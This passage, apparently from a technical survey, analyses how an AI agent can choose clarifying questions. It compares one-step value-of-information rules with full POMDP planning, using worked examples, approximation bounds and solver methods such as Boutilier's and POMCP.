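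This is the one-step rule for the score in the reports example, because 2ab/(a + b) is largest when the split is most even. With m equally likely intents, the agent has to rule out m − 1 of them, so the target is Q = 1 − 1/m. Since η = 1/m, Q/η is m − 1. For each bound, the table shows the highest average number of questions the one-step rule could need, as a multiple of the lowest possible average. The fourth column assumes that the list has 50 questions and that the best policy needs only as many as it would if every question halved the remaining intents.

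| Equally likely intents | Original claim, flawed proof | Corrected bound, Golovin and Krause | Esfandiari and colleagues | Al-Thani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 31.3 | 9.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 62.5 | 12.0 | 31.6 |

The most recent bound isn't the lowest in any row, because its advantage appears only when the list of questions is enormous, which is unusual in a dialogue. More importantly, even the lowest bound is too loose to be useful here. With 100 intents, the best policy needs at least 6.7 questions on average, and a factor of 9.9 would allow the one-step rule about 67, more than the list contains. The theorem does show that the ratio between the one-step rule's average and the best policy's grows at most logarithmically with the size of the problem, but only testing can show how the rule performs in a short dialogue.

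Al-Thani and colleagues tested the one-step rule on a database of 415 toxins and 79 symptoms, where the agent identifies a toxin by asking about symptoms. The database didn't record whether some toxins cause certain symptoms, so they filled those gaps at random to make five versions, then removed duplicates, which left about 400 toxins in each. The rule needed 8.7 questions on average, within 0.03 per cent of the minimum for any possible set of yes/no questions. When they kept only 15 randomly chosen symptoms, the rule was between 1.8 and 3.7 per cent above the minimum. Even the best policy for those 15 questions may not reach the minimum, so the rule could be closer to the best policy than these figures suggest.

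These are excellent results, but the problem suited the rule. Al-Thani and colleagues attribute its performance on the full database to the large number of questions that split the toxins fairly evenly. Filling the gaps at random may have created more such questions. All the answers were also reliable, and every toxin was equally likely.

The guarantee gets weaker when some intents are very rare. Golovin and Krause's bound for unequal probabilities is (1 + ln(1/p))², where p is the probability of the rarest intent. If p is one in a million, the factor is about 219. The agent can reduce this problem by choosing questions as if every intent had a probability of at least about 1/m², where m is the number of intents. The bound then depends on m instead of p.

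Wrong answers are a harder problem because they may lead the agent to permanently rule out the true intent. If errors are independent, the agent can repeat the question and use the most common answer. But a user who has misunderstood a question will probably misunderstand it again. Researchers have proved guarantees for these persistent errors by having the agent maximize a different score (the edge-cutting objectives described under "Repairing the one-step rule").

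### Why information gain is harder

Expected information gain is based on entropy instead of the probability ruled out. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012, first presented in 2005) gives an example in which information gain isn't submodular. Someone flips two fair coins, and the agent wants to know whether they landed differently. Seeing either coin alone gives no information about this, but seeing both gives the answer.

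Krause and Guestrin proved that information gain is submodular if the observations are independent once the hidden quantity is known. This condition fails for the coins, because once the agent knows that they landed differently, seeing one reveals the other. It would hold if the hidden quantity were the state of both coins. In a dialogue, the condition holds if θ includes everything that the answers depend on, apart from independent mistakes. It can fail if the agent tracks only the part of the intent that it needs for its decision.

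Under this condition, the greedy method gets at least 63 per cent of the information in the best fixed set of questions of a given size. This guarantee would suit a questionnaire, where the agent chooses all the questions before it hears any answers. It doesn't automatically extend to a dialogue, because submodularity for fixed sets averages over the possible answers, while adaptive submodularity must hold after every one of them.

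Suppose there are three possible intents, where A has a probability of 0.8 and B and C have 0.1 each. Asking "Is it B?" first has an expected information gain of 0.47 bits. If the agent instead starts with "Is it A?" and the user says no, B and C become equally likely, and the expected gain from "Is it B?" rises to 1 bit. This increase means that information gain isn't adaptive submodular, even when answers are completely reliable. Averaged over both answers to "Is it A?", the gain does fall, to 0.2 bits, because there is an 80% chance that the user says yes and leaves nothing to learn. By contrast, the share of the original probability that "Is it B?" is expected to rule out falls even after the user says no to A, from 0.18 to 0.1.

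Chen and co-authors studied the adaptive case in *Sequential Information Maximization: When is Greedy Near-optimal?* (2015). For reliable yes/no questions with equal costs, though, generalized binary search already has a bound on the number of questions needed to identify the intent. A question's information gain is highest when yes and no are equally likely, and falls steadily as the split becomes less even. The probability that the question is expected to rule out follows the same pattern, so both scores rank the questions in the same order. An agent that maximizes information gain therefore asks the same questions as generalized binary search, up to ties, and has the same bound.

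A multiple-choice question can have a higher information gain than a yes/no question but be expected to rule out less probability. For example, a question with three answers, whose probabilities are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, has an information gain of 1.18 bits and is expected to rule out 0.465 of the probability. An even yes/no question has an information gain of 1 bit and is expected to rule out 0.5.

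Even when information gain has diminishing returns, the one-step rule can begin with the wrong question. Liu, Chong and Scharf (2012), in *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models*, studied measurements of several hidden numbers that follow a normal distribution. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the numbers, plus noise. The amount by which a measurement reduces uncertainty depends only on the weights, so the agent could plan the whole series before seeing any results. Liu and colleagues found conditions under which the one-step rule is exactly optimal, and cases in which it provably isn't.

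Suppose a user has two independent preferences with variances of 3 and 1. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the preferences plus noise with a variance of 1, and the squares of the weights add up to at most 1. The one-step rule measures the first preference and then the second, which gives 1 bit plus 0.5, or 1.5 in total. A better plan measures a mixture of the two, with weights of about 0.82 and 0.58, and then the same mixture with the second weight made negative. Each mixture gives only 0.87 bits alone, so the one-step rule never starts with one, but together they give 1.53. These measurements aren't complementary, because 1.53 is less than twice 0.87. The one-step rule still makes the wrong first choice, but it gains only 2 per cent less information than the better plan.

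### When the property nearly holds

Adaptive submodularity fails if a single question gains value after a single history, even by a tiny amount. Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, measure how badly it fails. Their adaptive submodularity ratio, γ, compares the separate values of the questions in a policy with the value of the whole policy. For a policy π that starts after history ψ, this is

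Σ_q P(π asks q | ψ) · Δ(q | ψ) / Δ(π | ψ)

The numerator is the sum of each question's immediate gain multiplied by the probability that the policy asks it. The denominator is the expected gain from running the whole policy. γ is the lowest value of this fraction over all policies with at most k questions and all histories of up to ℓ answers. It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 for every k and ℓ exactly when the score is adaptive submodular.

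For an adaptive monotone score, the one-step rule then gets at least 1 − e^(−γℓ/k) of the best expected score. With equal numbers of questions (ℓ = k), the guarantee is 63 per cent when the ratio γ is 1, 39 per cent when it is 0.5, 10 per cent when it is 0.1, and zero when it is 0.

In the example with intents A, B and C, one policy asks "Is it A?" and then, if the user says no, "Is it B?". The first question is worth 0.72 bits. The second is worth 0.47 bits at the start, and the policy asks it two times in ten, so it adds 0.09. The whole policy is worth 0.92 bits, so the fraction is 0.81/0.92, or about 0.88. No other policy using these two questions has a lower fraction, so γ is 0.88 and the guarantee is 59 per cent. The one-step rule follows this policy and gets all the available information. As with the cost bounds, the guarantee can be much lower than real performance.

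Fujii and Sakaue calculated lower bounds on γ for some practical problems. In one, a company chooses k advertisements one at a time and sees which customers each one has reached. Under a general model of how advertisements influence people, γ is at least (k + 1)/2k, which is 0.67 for three advertisements and approaches 0.5 as k grows. Clarifying questions have no comparable general bound, because their γ depends on the list of questions and the belief. Calculating it exactly would mean checking every policy, which the one-step rule is supposed to avoid.

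A low ratio doesn't mean that planning will succeed either. Golovin and Krause prove, under standard assumptions about computation, that for some problems without adaptive submodularity, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best, where n is the number of questions and ε can be any small positive number. Their examples are treasure hunts in which the answers to certain groups of questions encode the treasure's location in a complicated way.

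### A good score and a good action

An agent that wants to act well should maximize EVOI, but EVOI isn't adaptive submodular in general, as the next section proves. The guarantees above therefore don't cover the version of the one-step rule that REVOIR uses.

They also leave out the cost of asking when the agent must decide for itself when to stop. Suppose the best plan would improve the final action by 10 and its questions would cost 7, for a net gain of 3. Even if the 63 per cent guarantee applied, an agent that asked the same number of questions at the same cost might improve the action by only 6.3, for a net loss of 0.7, so it would have done better to ask nothing. The target guarantee does count the cost of questions, but it assumes that the agent must reach the target. An agent that has to identify the intent completely may keep asking long after the best action is clear.

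Maximizing a different score brings back the guarantee, but a question with a high score may not improve the agent's final action. In the Sam example, an agent that maximized information gain would ask about the report's purpose, although the answer had an EVOI of 0. An agent that maximizes the expected probability ruled out would make the same mistake, because that question rules out 0.5 on average and "Which Sam?" only 0.42. If this agent can ask only one question, it gets the best score any policy could achieve, but its final action is no better than if it had asked nothing.

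## Questions that are worthless alone and valuable together

Sometimes one answer isn't enough to change what the agent does. In the example with the two Sams, "Which Sam?" had no value when the user answered wrongly three times in ten. Suppose the agent can also ask a second, differently worded question about the recipient, and that a user who gets one question wrong is no more likely to get the other wrong. Both answers will be "Brandt" 21 per cent of the time, and when they are, the probability that the user means Brandt rises to 0.7. Sending the report to Brandt is then worth 4 and sending it to Adler is worth −4, a difference of 8. The two questions together therefore have an EVOI of 0.21 × 8 = 1.68, although each has an EVOI of 0 alone.

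The agent needs the second question only if the first answer is "Brandt", which happens 42 per cent of the time. If each question carries a penalty of 1, the plan's average penalty is 1.42 and its net gain is 0.26, but an agent following the one-step rule asks neither question.

Such questions are complementary, or in symbols:

EVOI(q₁, q₂) > EVOI(q₁) + EVOI(q₂)

The left side is the expected gain from hearing both answers before acting. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, first published in 1991, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) warned builders of medical expert systems that tests can be worthless alone but valuable together. They also noticed that the one-step procedure contradicts itself by assuming each test is the last and then considering more.

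### Six resorts around a lake

Boutilier constructed an example in which the one-step rule never asks a first question, although the answers would rule out many possibilities. His version has seven abstract outcomes and seven decisions, but a holiday booking can have the same structure. Six resorts, numbered 1 to 6 in order, surround a lake, so resort 6 is next to resort 1. The client likes two neighbouring resorts and dislikes the other four, and the six possible pairs are equally likely. The average utility is 0.95 for a resort the client likes and 0.05 for one they dislike.

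The booking assistant can choose from six packages. Each package sends the client to one of two neighbouring resorts with equal probability. The assistant can also book a familiar hotel in town, which has an average utility of 0.75.

A package is worth 0.95 if the client likes both its resorts, 0.5 if they like one, and 0.05 if they like neither. With no information, every package is therefore worth (0.95 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.05)/6 = 0.35, and the assistant should book the hotel. The table shows what happens if it asks whether the client likes resort 2, and then whether they like resort 3.

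| Answers so far | Pairs still possible | Best package | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.35 | 0.75 (hotel) |
| "Yes" to resort 2 | 2 | 0.725 | 0.75 (hotel) |
| "No" to resort 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 (hotel) |
| "No" to both resorts | 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 (hotel) |
| "Yes" to at least one, after both questions | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 (package) |

A "yes" to resort 2 leaves the pairs 1–2 and 2–3. Either package has an even chance of matching the client's pair exactly and otherwise includes one resort they like, so its average value is (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725, just below the hotel's value. The assistant would book the hotel after either answer, so the question has an EVOI of 0. By symmetry, so does the same question about any other resort.

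Boutilier's system can also ask whether the client's utility for a resort is above some exact level, but one answer wouldn't improve on the hotel. Even if the client gave resort 2 the maximum utility of 1, the best package would only reach 0.75, the same as the hotel. Boutilier assumed that 3 per cent of answers would be wrong. Errors make a single answer even less informative, so under the one-step rule the system asks nothing with or without them.

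Asking about resorts 2 and 3 is worth 0.10, although either question alone is worth nothing. With both answers, the assistant knows the client's pair half the time and books the hotel otherwise, so the expected value rises from 0.75 to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.85.

A full plan does even better. The assistant first asks about resort 2. If the client likes it, a question about resort 3 identifies which pair they have in mind. If not, four pairs remain. The assistant then asks about resort 4, which leaves two pairs, and a third question identifies the right one. The plan takes two questions a third of the time and three otherwise, or 2.67 on average. It always finds the right package, worth 0.95. After Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, the net value is about 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the one-step rule. The policy Boutilier computed, using a method described in the next section,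 has the same structure. He printed two sample paths from it, one with two questions and one with three.

This example violates diminishing returns. Asking about resort 3 has an EVOI of 0 at the start, 0.20 after a "yes" to resort 2, and 0.10 when averaged over both answers about resort 2. EVOI is therefore neither submodular nor adaptive submodular. The ratio γ that Fujii and Sakaue use to measure such violations is zero, and so is their guarantee. The upper limit from the previous section, which adds up the largest gains from single questions, would also be zero, wrongly implying that no plan could achieve anything.

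The example holds for a range of hotel values. At 0.02 per question, the one-step rule leads to a first question only if the hotel is worth less than about 0.67, while the full plan is worthwhile whenever the hotel is worth less than about 0.90. Between those values, the one-step rule leads to no questions, even though the full plan would be worthwhile.

### Why simple models don't help

The client's tastes in that example have an unusual structure, because each resort matters only in combination with its neighbours. But complementary questions can also arise in a naive Bayes model, one of the simplest in statistics, where all the observations depend on a hidden quantity and are independent of each other once it is known. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, proved that EVOI isn't submodular even in this model.

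In their counterexample, a hidden label is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The agent can make two observations, each of which shows the correct label three times in four. It can then name a label or decline. A correct label is worth 1, a wrong one −3, and declining 0.

With no observations, the agent declines. After one observation, it is 75 per cent sure of the label, but naming it has an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as declining. After two observations, the agent names the label if they agree and declines if they disagree. Both are right with probability 9/16 and both are wrong with probability 1/16, so the pair is worth 9/16 − 3 × 1/16 = 0.375, although each observation alone is worth 0. Krause and Guestrin explain that an agent may need several observations before it changes its action.

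A formula in Heckerman and colleagues' paper shows exactly where this comes from. Suppose acting gains B if a hypothesis is true and loses C if it is false. The agent should act only if the probability of the hypothesis is above

p* = C / (C + B)

Here, C is 3 and B is 1, so the threshold is 0.75. Heckerman and colleagues express each piece of evidence as a weight, the logarithm of how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In a naive Bayes model, these weights add up. Each observation that supports the label has a weight of ln 3, or 1.10, and the total must exceed 1.10 before the agent acts. One observation only brings the total to 1.10, so it has no value alone, but a second takes the total past the threshold.

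With the same stakes, two observations are worthless separately and valuable together at any accuracy above 63 per cent and no higher than 75. At 60 per cent, even two observations that agree aren't enough to change the agent's decision. Three are worth 0.024 together, but an agent that looked only two questions ahead would ask nothing.

Information gain behaves differently in this model. The first observation provides 0.19 bits and the second adds only 0.14, consistent with Krause and Guestrin's earlier result on independent observations. An agent that scored questions by information gain would therefore start asking.

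Checking every set of questions for hidden value would be useful, but it is also difficult. Krause and Guestrin proved that calculating the EVOI of a set is #P-complete even in naive Bayes models, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a complicated logical formula. In the problem they used for the proof, the agent changes its decision only if every observation has the same particular result, so no smaller set has any value.

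### Asking the wrong question first

The one-step rule can also go wrong by choosing a question that looks slightly useful over one that would make the next question more useful. Suppose a user asks an assistant to publish "the project page". The user has eight projects and is equally likely to mean any of them. Each project has an even chance of needing a manager's approval, independently of the others. The assistant must find out whether the project the user means needs approval. It can ask "Which project?", or it can ask about a named project, such as "Does project 1 need approval?" The user always answers correctly.

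"Which project?" is a context question. Every project has the same even chance of needing approval, so the answer provides 0 bits of information about approval. But the assistant needs it to choose the next question. Once the assistant knows the project, asking whether that project needs approval provides the full 1 bit. The best plan therefore always takes two questions.

Asking about project 1 first gives about 0.011 bits of information. There is a one in eight chance that the user means project 1, so the answer predicts the right decision with probability 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 9/16. An agent that maximizes information gain prefers 0.011 bits to 0, so it starts with project 1.

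The next table shows how the scores change. For EVOI, a correct decision about approval is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

| What the assistant knows | Next question | Information gain (bits) | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Which project? | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | Does project 1 need approval? | 0.011 | 0.0625 |
| The answer for project 1 | Which project? | 0.114 | 0 |
| The answer for project 1 | Does project 2 need approval? | 0.011 | 0 |
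| Which project it is | Does that project need approval? | 1 | 0.5 |

After hearing about project 1, the agent that maximizes information gain asks the context question, which now scores 0.114 bits. One time in eight, the user means project 1 and the agent finishes after two questions. Otherwise, it needs a third. The average is (1/8) × 2 + (7/8) × 3 = 2.875 questions, which is 0.875 more than the best plan needs. With a hundred projects, the average rises only to 2.99, while the best plan still needs two.

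An agent that maximizes EVOI does much worse if it can stop and guess. With a penalty of 0.02 per question, it also asks about project 1. If the user says that project 1 needs approval, the agent's best guess is that the requested project does too. If it then learned that the user meant another project, that project would be as likely to need approval as not, so the agent would have no reason to change its guess. Asking about project 2 wouldn't change it either. Every remaining question has an EVOI of 0, so the agent stops. It is right only 56 per cent of the time, for a net value of 0.54. The two-question plan is always right and has a net value of 0.96.

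The assistant chooses the right first question if it measures information about everything it doesn't know, instead of just approval. Learning which of eight projects the user means provides 3 bits, so the assistant asks that first. But asking whether a project is approved now provides 1 bit for every project, including the seven that don't matter. If the assistant chose among them at random until it reached the right one, it would need 5.5 questions in total on average.

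The loss can also be small in less artificial problems. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a simulated game of guessing animals, the opening question with the highest immediate information gain left about 28 possible animals after two questions, compared with about 26 when the choice took both questions into account. (Experiments with context questions belong to the section on how often questions depend on one another.)

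A first question can also be a poor choice because it limits what the agent can ask next. In *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements*, Loxley and Cheung (2021) describe a ship searching for a submarine on a three-by-three grid. The sonar covers the ship's square and the squares directly above, below and beside it. Between readings, the ship moves one square diagonally or two squares in a straight line.

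Starting in the centre covers five squares, the most possible, but leaves the four corners. The ship can then move only to corners or back to the centre, so it may need four readings. Starting in the middle of an edge covers only four squares at first, but the ship never needs more than three readings, and the average falls from 2 to about 1.8. In the dialogue model used so far, the agent can ask any remaining question at any point, so the loss from starting in the centre comes from the ship's limited movement and not from complementary questions.

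### When the detour never ends

The agent looking for the right project soon returned to the context question. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, constructed a problem in which the agent would never return to such a question.

Suppose a user wants one of 1,024 numbered documents. Ten yes/no questions would be enough to find the number by binary search, but the answers to these questions are either all normal or all reversed, with equal probability. An eleventh question reveals which. The agent can also ask about a single document, such as "Is it document 37?", and those answers are never reversed.

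The best plan is to ask about the code and then ask the ten coded questions, 11 questions in all. The one-step rule assigns no value to any of these questions at the start, because learning the code doesn't make any document more likely, and neither does the answer to a coded question without the code. "Is it document 37?" has at least a small chance of a "yes", so the agent asks about the documents one at a time and needs about 512 questions on average.

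Each "no" rules out one document, but the question about the code is still worthless, so the agent has no reason to change its approach. In the project example, by contrast, asking about project 1 raised the score of the context question from 0 to 0.114 bits, because the assistant could then use the knowledge that project 1 was the right one.

Golovin and colleagues attributed the failure to complementarities among the tests. They proved that switching between EVOI, information gain about the document, and any other one-step score may not help if the score depends only on the agent's belief about which document the user wants. The best plan needs log₂ n questions, where n is the number of combinations of document and code, while the one-step rule needs at least n/(4 log₂ n) times as many. With 1,024 documents, n is 2,048 and the ratio is about 47. The ratio grows almost in proportion to n,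 whereas under adaptive submodularity it grows at most logarithmically.

A score can avoid this problem if it also counts information about the code. The code question and each coded question then provide 1 bit each, far more than a question about a single document, and the agent finishes in 11 questions. The same change hurt in the project example, because it rewarded the agent for learning about irrelevant projects. Extra information helps only if the agent will need it for its final choice.

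### What decides the size of the loss

In the lake example, the one-step rule loses value almost entirely because it lets the assistant stop before asking anything. Suppose the assistant had to ask about one resort and could then follow the rule. After a "yes", a question about a neighbouring resort would be worth 0.20. After a "no", the best next question would be worth 0.05, still enough to justify asking it. The assistant would always find the right pair. It would need 2.83 questions on average, compared with 2.67 for the best plan, and its net value would be 0.893 instead of 0.897.

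The stopping rule in Chajewska and colleagues' prenatal testing system could make the assistant keep asking questions. In the lake example, the expected loss from acting now is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, so with a threshold below 0.20, the assistant wouldn't stop at the start. It could then choose one of the six resorts at random, since all are equally good places to begin. Forcing the agent to continue wouldn't help with the coded documents, because there it already continues but asks the wrong questions.

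An agent that keeps going may waste only one question if the answers it collects make the neglected question look useful, as they did for the project, but it may waste hundreds if they never do. An agent that can stop may instead lose most of the value of the final action, up to the value of perfect information. The one-step scores don't distinguish these cases, because an EVOI of 0 for every question could mean that nothing is worth learning, or that the agent needs two answers before it can use either.

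The loss also depends on the available actions and questions. If the assistant could book resort 2 directly, a client who liked it would get 0.95 after a single "yes". The question would then have an EVOI of (1/3) × 0.20 = 0.067, and an assistant following the one-step rule would ask it. The assistant could also ask "Which two neighbouring resorts do you like?", which is worth 0.20 by itself. Under the one-step rule, the assistant would ask this question if it cost less than 0.20. Asking it would be better than the plan of separate questions if it cost less than about 0.053.

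Similarly, the single question "Does this project need approval?" would settle the project example, if the user could answer it. An agent that writes its own questions can therefore sometimes combine questions that are only useful together into one. This works less well when answers are unreliable, as with the two Sams, because the agent needs two answers that agree, and a longer question about the recipient still gets only one.

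## The case for planning the whole dialogue

In the examples of the two Sams and the six resorts, the agent needs to value a question by the best dialogue that could follow it. Boutilier proposed a way to do this in 2002, using a model from robotics and operations research.

### Questions in a POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes an agent that makes a series of choices without seeing the true state of the world. A typical example is a robot that isn't sure which corridor it is in. Each move changes the robot's position and may give it a clue about where it is.

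In a dialogue, the hidden state is the user's intent, which never changes, and the agent's moves are its questions and final actions. Recent work with language models describes dialogue the same way. One example is *IntentRL* (2026), which trains an agent to clarify research requests.

As before, V(b) is the value of acting at once. V*(b) is the value of continuing in the best possible way, whether by asking or by acting:

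V*(b) = max { V(b), max_q [ Σ_y p(y | q) · V*(b_y) − c(q) ] }

This is the Bellman equation. The first option in the braces is to act now. The second is to ask the best question, incur its penalty, receive the answer and continue optimally from the new belief. V* appears on both sides, so the agent needs the values of later beliefs to compute the value of the present one.

The one-step rule makes the same comparison with V in place of V* on the right. The true advantage of asking q over acting now is

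EVOI(q) − c(q) + Σ_y p(y | q) · [V*(b_y) − V(b_y)]

The first two terms are the net value that the one-step rule uses. The remaining sum is the value of being able to ask again. It can't be negative, because the agent can always act instead. So if the probabilities are accurate, the one-step rule never asks a question when the best plan is to act. It can only go wrong by stopping too early or asking the wrong question.

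Suppose each question subtracts 1 from the value of the dialogue. For the user who answers "Which Sam?" wrongly three times in ten, the first question has an EVOI of 0, so its one-step value is −1. But 42 per cent of the time the answer is "Brandt", which makes the two Sams equally likely. Acting is then worth 0, while asking a second, differently worded question is worth 4 − 1 = 3. The option to ask again therefore adds 0.42 × 3 = 1.26, which raises the plan's net value from −1 to 0.26.

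### Stopping, wrong answers and unequal costs

If the agent can keep rewording the question and the user's errors stay independent, the best policy is to keep asking until one Sam has a probability of at least 0.84. This takes 2.4 questions on average and has a net value of 4.45, compared with 4.26 for a plan of at most two questions and 4 for acting at once. At 0.84, acting is worth 6.90 and asking again only 6.06. The stakes, the error rate and the penalty for each question determine this threshold, so the designer doesn't have to choose it.

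The same equation also covers questions with different costs. Suppose the agent can also phone the user, which always gives the right answer but costs 5.5. The call has an EVOI of 6, so an agent following the one-step rule phones immediately, and that plan is worth 4.5. A better plan is to ask the unreliable question first, which costs less, and phone only if the answer is "Brandt". This plan is worth 4.89, even though the agent will sometimes act on a wrong "Adler". The one-step rule excludes it because the unreliable question has a net value of −1 on its own.

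Some versions use a discount instead of a cost, and others, such as Boutilier's equation, use both. In *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025), the discount shrinks the reward with each question, which stops the agent from asking indefinitely.

### A better opening question

Planning can also change the kind of question an agent should ask first. In *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) studied an agent that can ask any question with a fixed number of possible answers. Their result for a single question is similar to Viappiani and Boutilier's. Asking the user to choose between available actions is enough when the agent has one question, but no longer enough when it has two.

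Suppose the user wants one of four equally likely flights, which is worth 10, and the others are worth almost nothing. Asking "Do you prefer flight 1 or flight 2?" raises the expected value from 2.5 to 5. Asking "Is the best flight among 1 and 2, or among 3 and 4?" does the same, so the one-step rule rates the questions equally. But after the question about groups, one more question identifies the flight and raises the value to 10. After the choice between flights 1 and 2, the best second question raises it only to 7.5, because a user who wants flight 3 or 4 still has to pick 1 or 2, which leaves three flights possible.

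A series of n questions with k answers each can distinguish at most kⁿ cases, so it is worth no more than the best single question with kⁿ answers. Cohn and colleagues use this limit to make planning easier. To plan three yes/no questions about 20 flights, the agent can look for the best eight flights to offer, then split them into groups. Checking every set of eight means comparing 125,970 sets. Adding the most useful flight one at a time takes only 132 comparisons, and the resulting set is guaranteed to have at least 63 per cent of the best set's value.

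This shortcut assumes that the user can answer any question correctly, and it ignores the burden of asking. Cohn and colleagues accept that people would struggle with questions about groups unless the groups match familiar categories. For example, a traveler can easily choose between morning and evening flights, but would find it hard to choose between two arbitrary lists of flights.

### The size of the tree

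With a fixed list of questions, the agent usually has to search a tree of possible dialogues. Ten yes/no questions give 20 question-and-answer pairs at each step, so a tree five questions deep has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, leaves. If a language model judged the leaves one at a time, at one second each, it would take 37 days.

Leaving out repeated questions reduces the number of leaves to 967,680. The agent can save more computation if each answer depends only on the question and the intent. Since the intent never changes, the same answers then lead to the same belief in any order, so the agent can reuse its calculations. Ten questions have only 12,585 sets of up to five answers, but fifty have about 72 million, and an agent that writes its own questions has no fixed list. Most POMDPs can't feasibly be solved exactly, so practical solvers approximate.

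### Solving the problem before the user arrives

Boutilier's solver estimates the value of each question before any dialogue begins. The user's utility for each outcome can be any number between 0 and 1, so the solver can't list every belief and represents a belief as a mixture of simpler distributions. In the resort example, the mixture has one component for each pair of resorts the client might like.

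For each type of question, the solver fits a quadratic formula that predicts the question's value under a given belief. It picks a belief and a question, calculates the question's value from the Bellman equation using its current formulas, and adjusts the formula so that its prediction is closer to the result. Each such calculation is called a "backup".

In a test with four outcomes and six decisions, Boutilier's computer took 83 seconds to run 64,000 two-stage backups, which use the same calculation as the one-step rule because one question leads straight to a decision. Another 160,000 backups that allowed further questions took about 3.3 hours, mainly because each one included a search for the best next question. In a test with 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, a full backup took 0.57 seconds, or 38 hours for the 240,000 he ran. Once the formulas were ready, though, the system could choose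 a question in a few hundredths of a second.

Boutilier reported that the system frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. In some runs of the resort example, it kept asking about one resort when it already had enough information to book. He blamed the crude quadratic formulas, which sometimes overestimated a question's value.

Boutilier's method for mixtures may also be at fault. To value a question under a mixed belief, the solver averages the question's values under the separate components. His proof that this is exact assumes that the best value after an answer is also an average over the components, which holds only if one way of continuing is best for all of them. Otherwise, the average is calculated as if the agent will know which component is true.

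In the example of the two Sams, the user means Adler in one component and Brandt in the other. An agent that knew which component applied would get 10 either way. The average therefore gives "What is it for?" a value of 10 before costs, although an agent that acted after hearing the answer would get only 4. Errors of this kind always make questions look better than they are, which fits the behaviour Boutilier saw.

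The paper also provides little evidence of how much planning helps in general. It compares the planner with the one-step rule only on the resort problem, which Boutilier designed to make the one-step rule fail, and leaves the systematic comparison to a longer version.

### Using symmetry

*The Permutable POMDP* (Doshi and Roy, 2008) shows how to plan with far fewer beliefs. Suppose a home assistant thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the user wants the television on and a 10 per cent chance that they want a CD. If the two requests are equally easy to mishear and mistakes about them are equally annoying, the assistant should take the same kind of action when the probabilities are reversed, with the two requests swapped, so it doesn't need to plan for each belief separately.

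The solver therefore sorts the probabilities from highest to lowest. It chooses whether to ask an open question, confirm the most likely request or carry it out, and then fills in which request that is. With ten possible requests, up to 3,628,800 beliefs can differ only in which request has which probability, and the solver treats them all as one. The method is exact if every relabelling of the requests can be matched by a relabelling of the questions, answers and actions that leaves all rewards and probabilities unchanged.

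Doshi and Roy tested a new solver on simulated users with 5 to 50 possible goals. An open question produced the right goal half the time, and a confirmation question was more reliable. The system earned 100 points for carrying out the right request and lost 200 for carrying out the wrong one. The new solver was orders of magnitude faster than a standard one and earned about the same reward. When both solvers could use only 100 sample beliefs, the standard solver did worse as the number of goals grew, while the new one stayed close to the best possible result.

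The condition rules out the resort example. If the pairs 1–2 and 4–5 swap places and the other pairs stay put, pairs that shared a resort no longer do, and no relabelling of the packages can fix that. The method is best suited to deciding how often to ask and when to confirm, but the harder cases for the one-step rule involve questions that prepare for other questions. Doshi and Roy describe the symmetry as a simplification, since some requests are easier to confuse than others. They suggest that a solver could start from the symmetric solution when solving a more realistic model.

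### Simulating dialogues

The agent can also plan during the dialogue, starting from its current belief. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced POMCP, a widely used method for this kind of planning that could be applied to clarifying dialogues.

1. The agent picks a possible intent at random, in proportion to its belief.
2. It simulates a dialogue with a user who has that intent. At each step, it chooses the question or final action with the highest average result so far, plus a bonus for options it has rarely tried.
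3. When it reaches a dialogue history that isn't in its tree, it adds the history and finishes the simulation with a simple rule, such as choosing at random.
4. It uses the result to update the averages for every step on the way.

After many simulations, the agent takes the option with the best average, hears the real answer and starts again from there. It needs a simulator but no table of probabilities, and it spends most of its time on the promising parts of the tree. Silver and Veness proved that, with a correct belief, the estimates converge to the best possible values for dialogues of limited length. They could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second, on problems that included the game Battleship. A simulator that has to call a language model for every answer is much slower. (Results from language-model tree search come under "Whether planning survives errors about the user".)

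In *Preference Construction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use tree search to choose which two options a user should compare next. They argue that planning between questions works better here than solving the whole problem beforehand, because the agent doesn't spend time on beliefs that never arise. They report that, within a limited number of questions, their method reduced uncertainty more than simpler rules did. But their planner chooses questions to reduce the variance of its estimates of the user's preferences, so it has the same weakness as one that maximizes information gain.

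Free-text answers cause a less obvious problem, because a simulated user may never phrase an answer the same way twice. Each simulation would then start a new branch, and the tree would stay shallow. The planner can limit the number of branches, but *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) shows that this isn't enough when observations can take any value in a continuous range, so that no two are identical. Each branch then contains only the hidden state that produced its observation, and the planner behaves as if it will know the true state after one step. The paper proves for one version of POMCP that extra computing time doesn't correct this.

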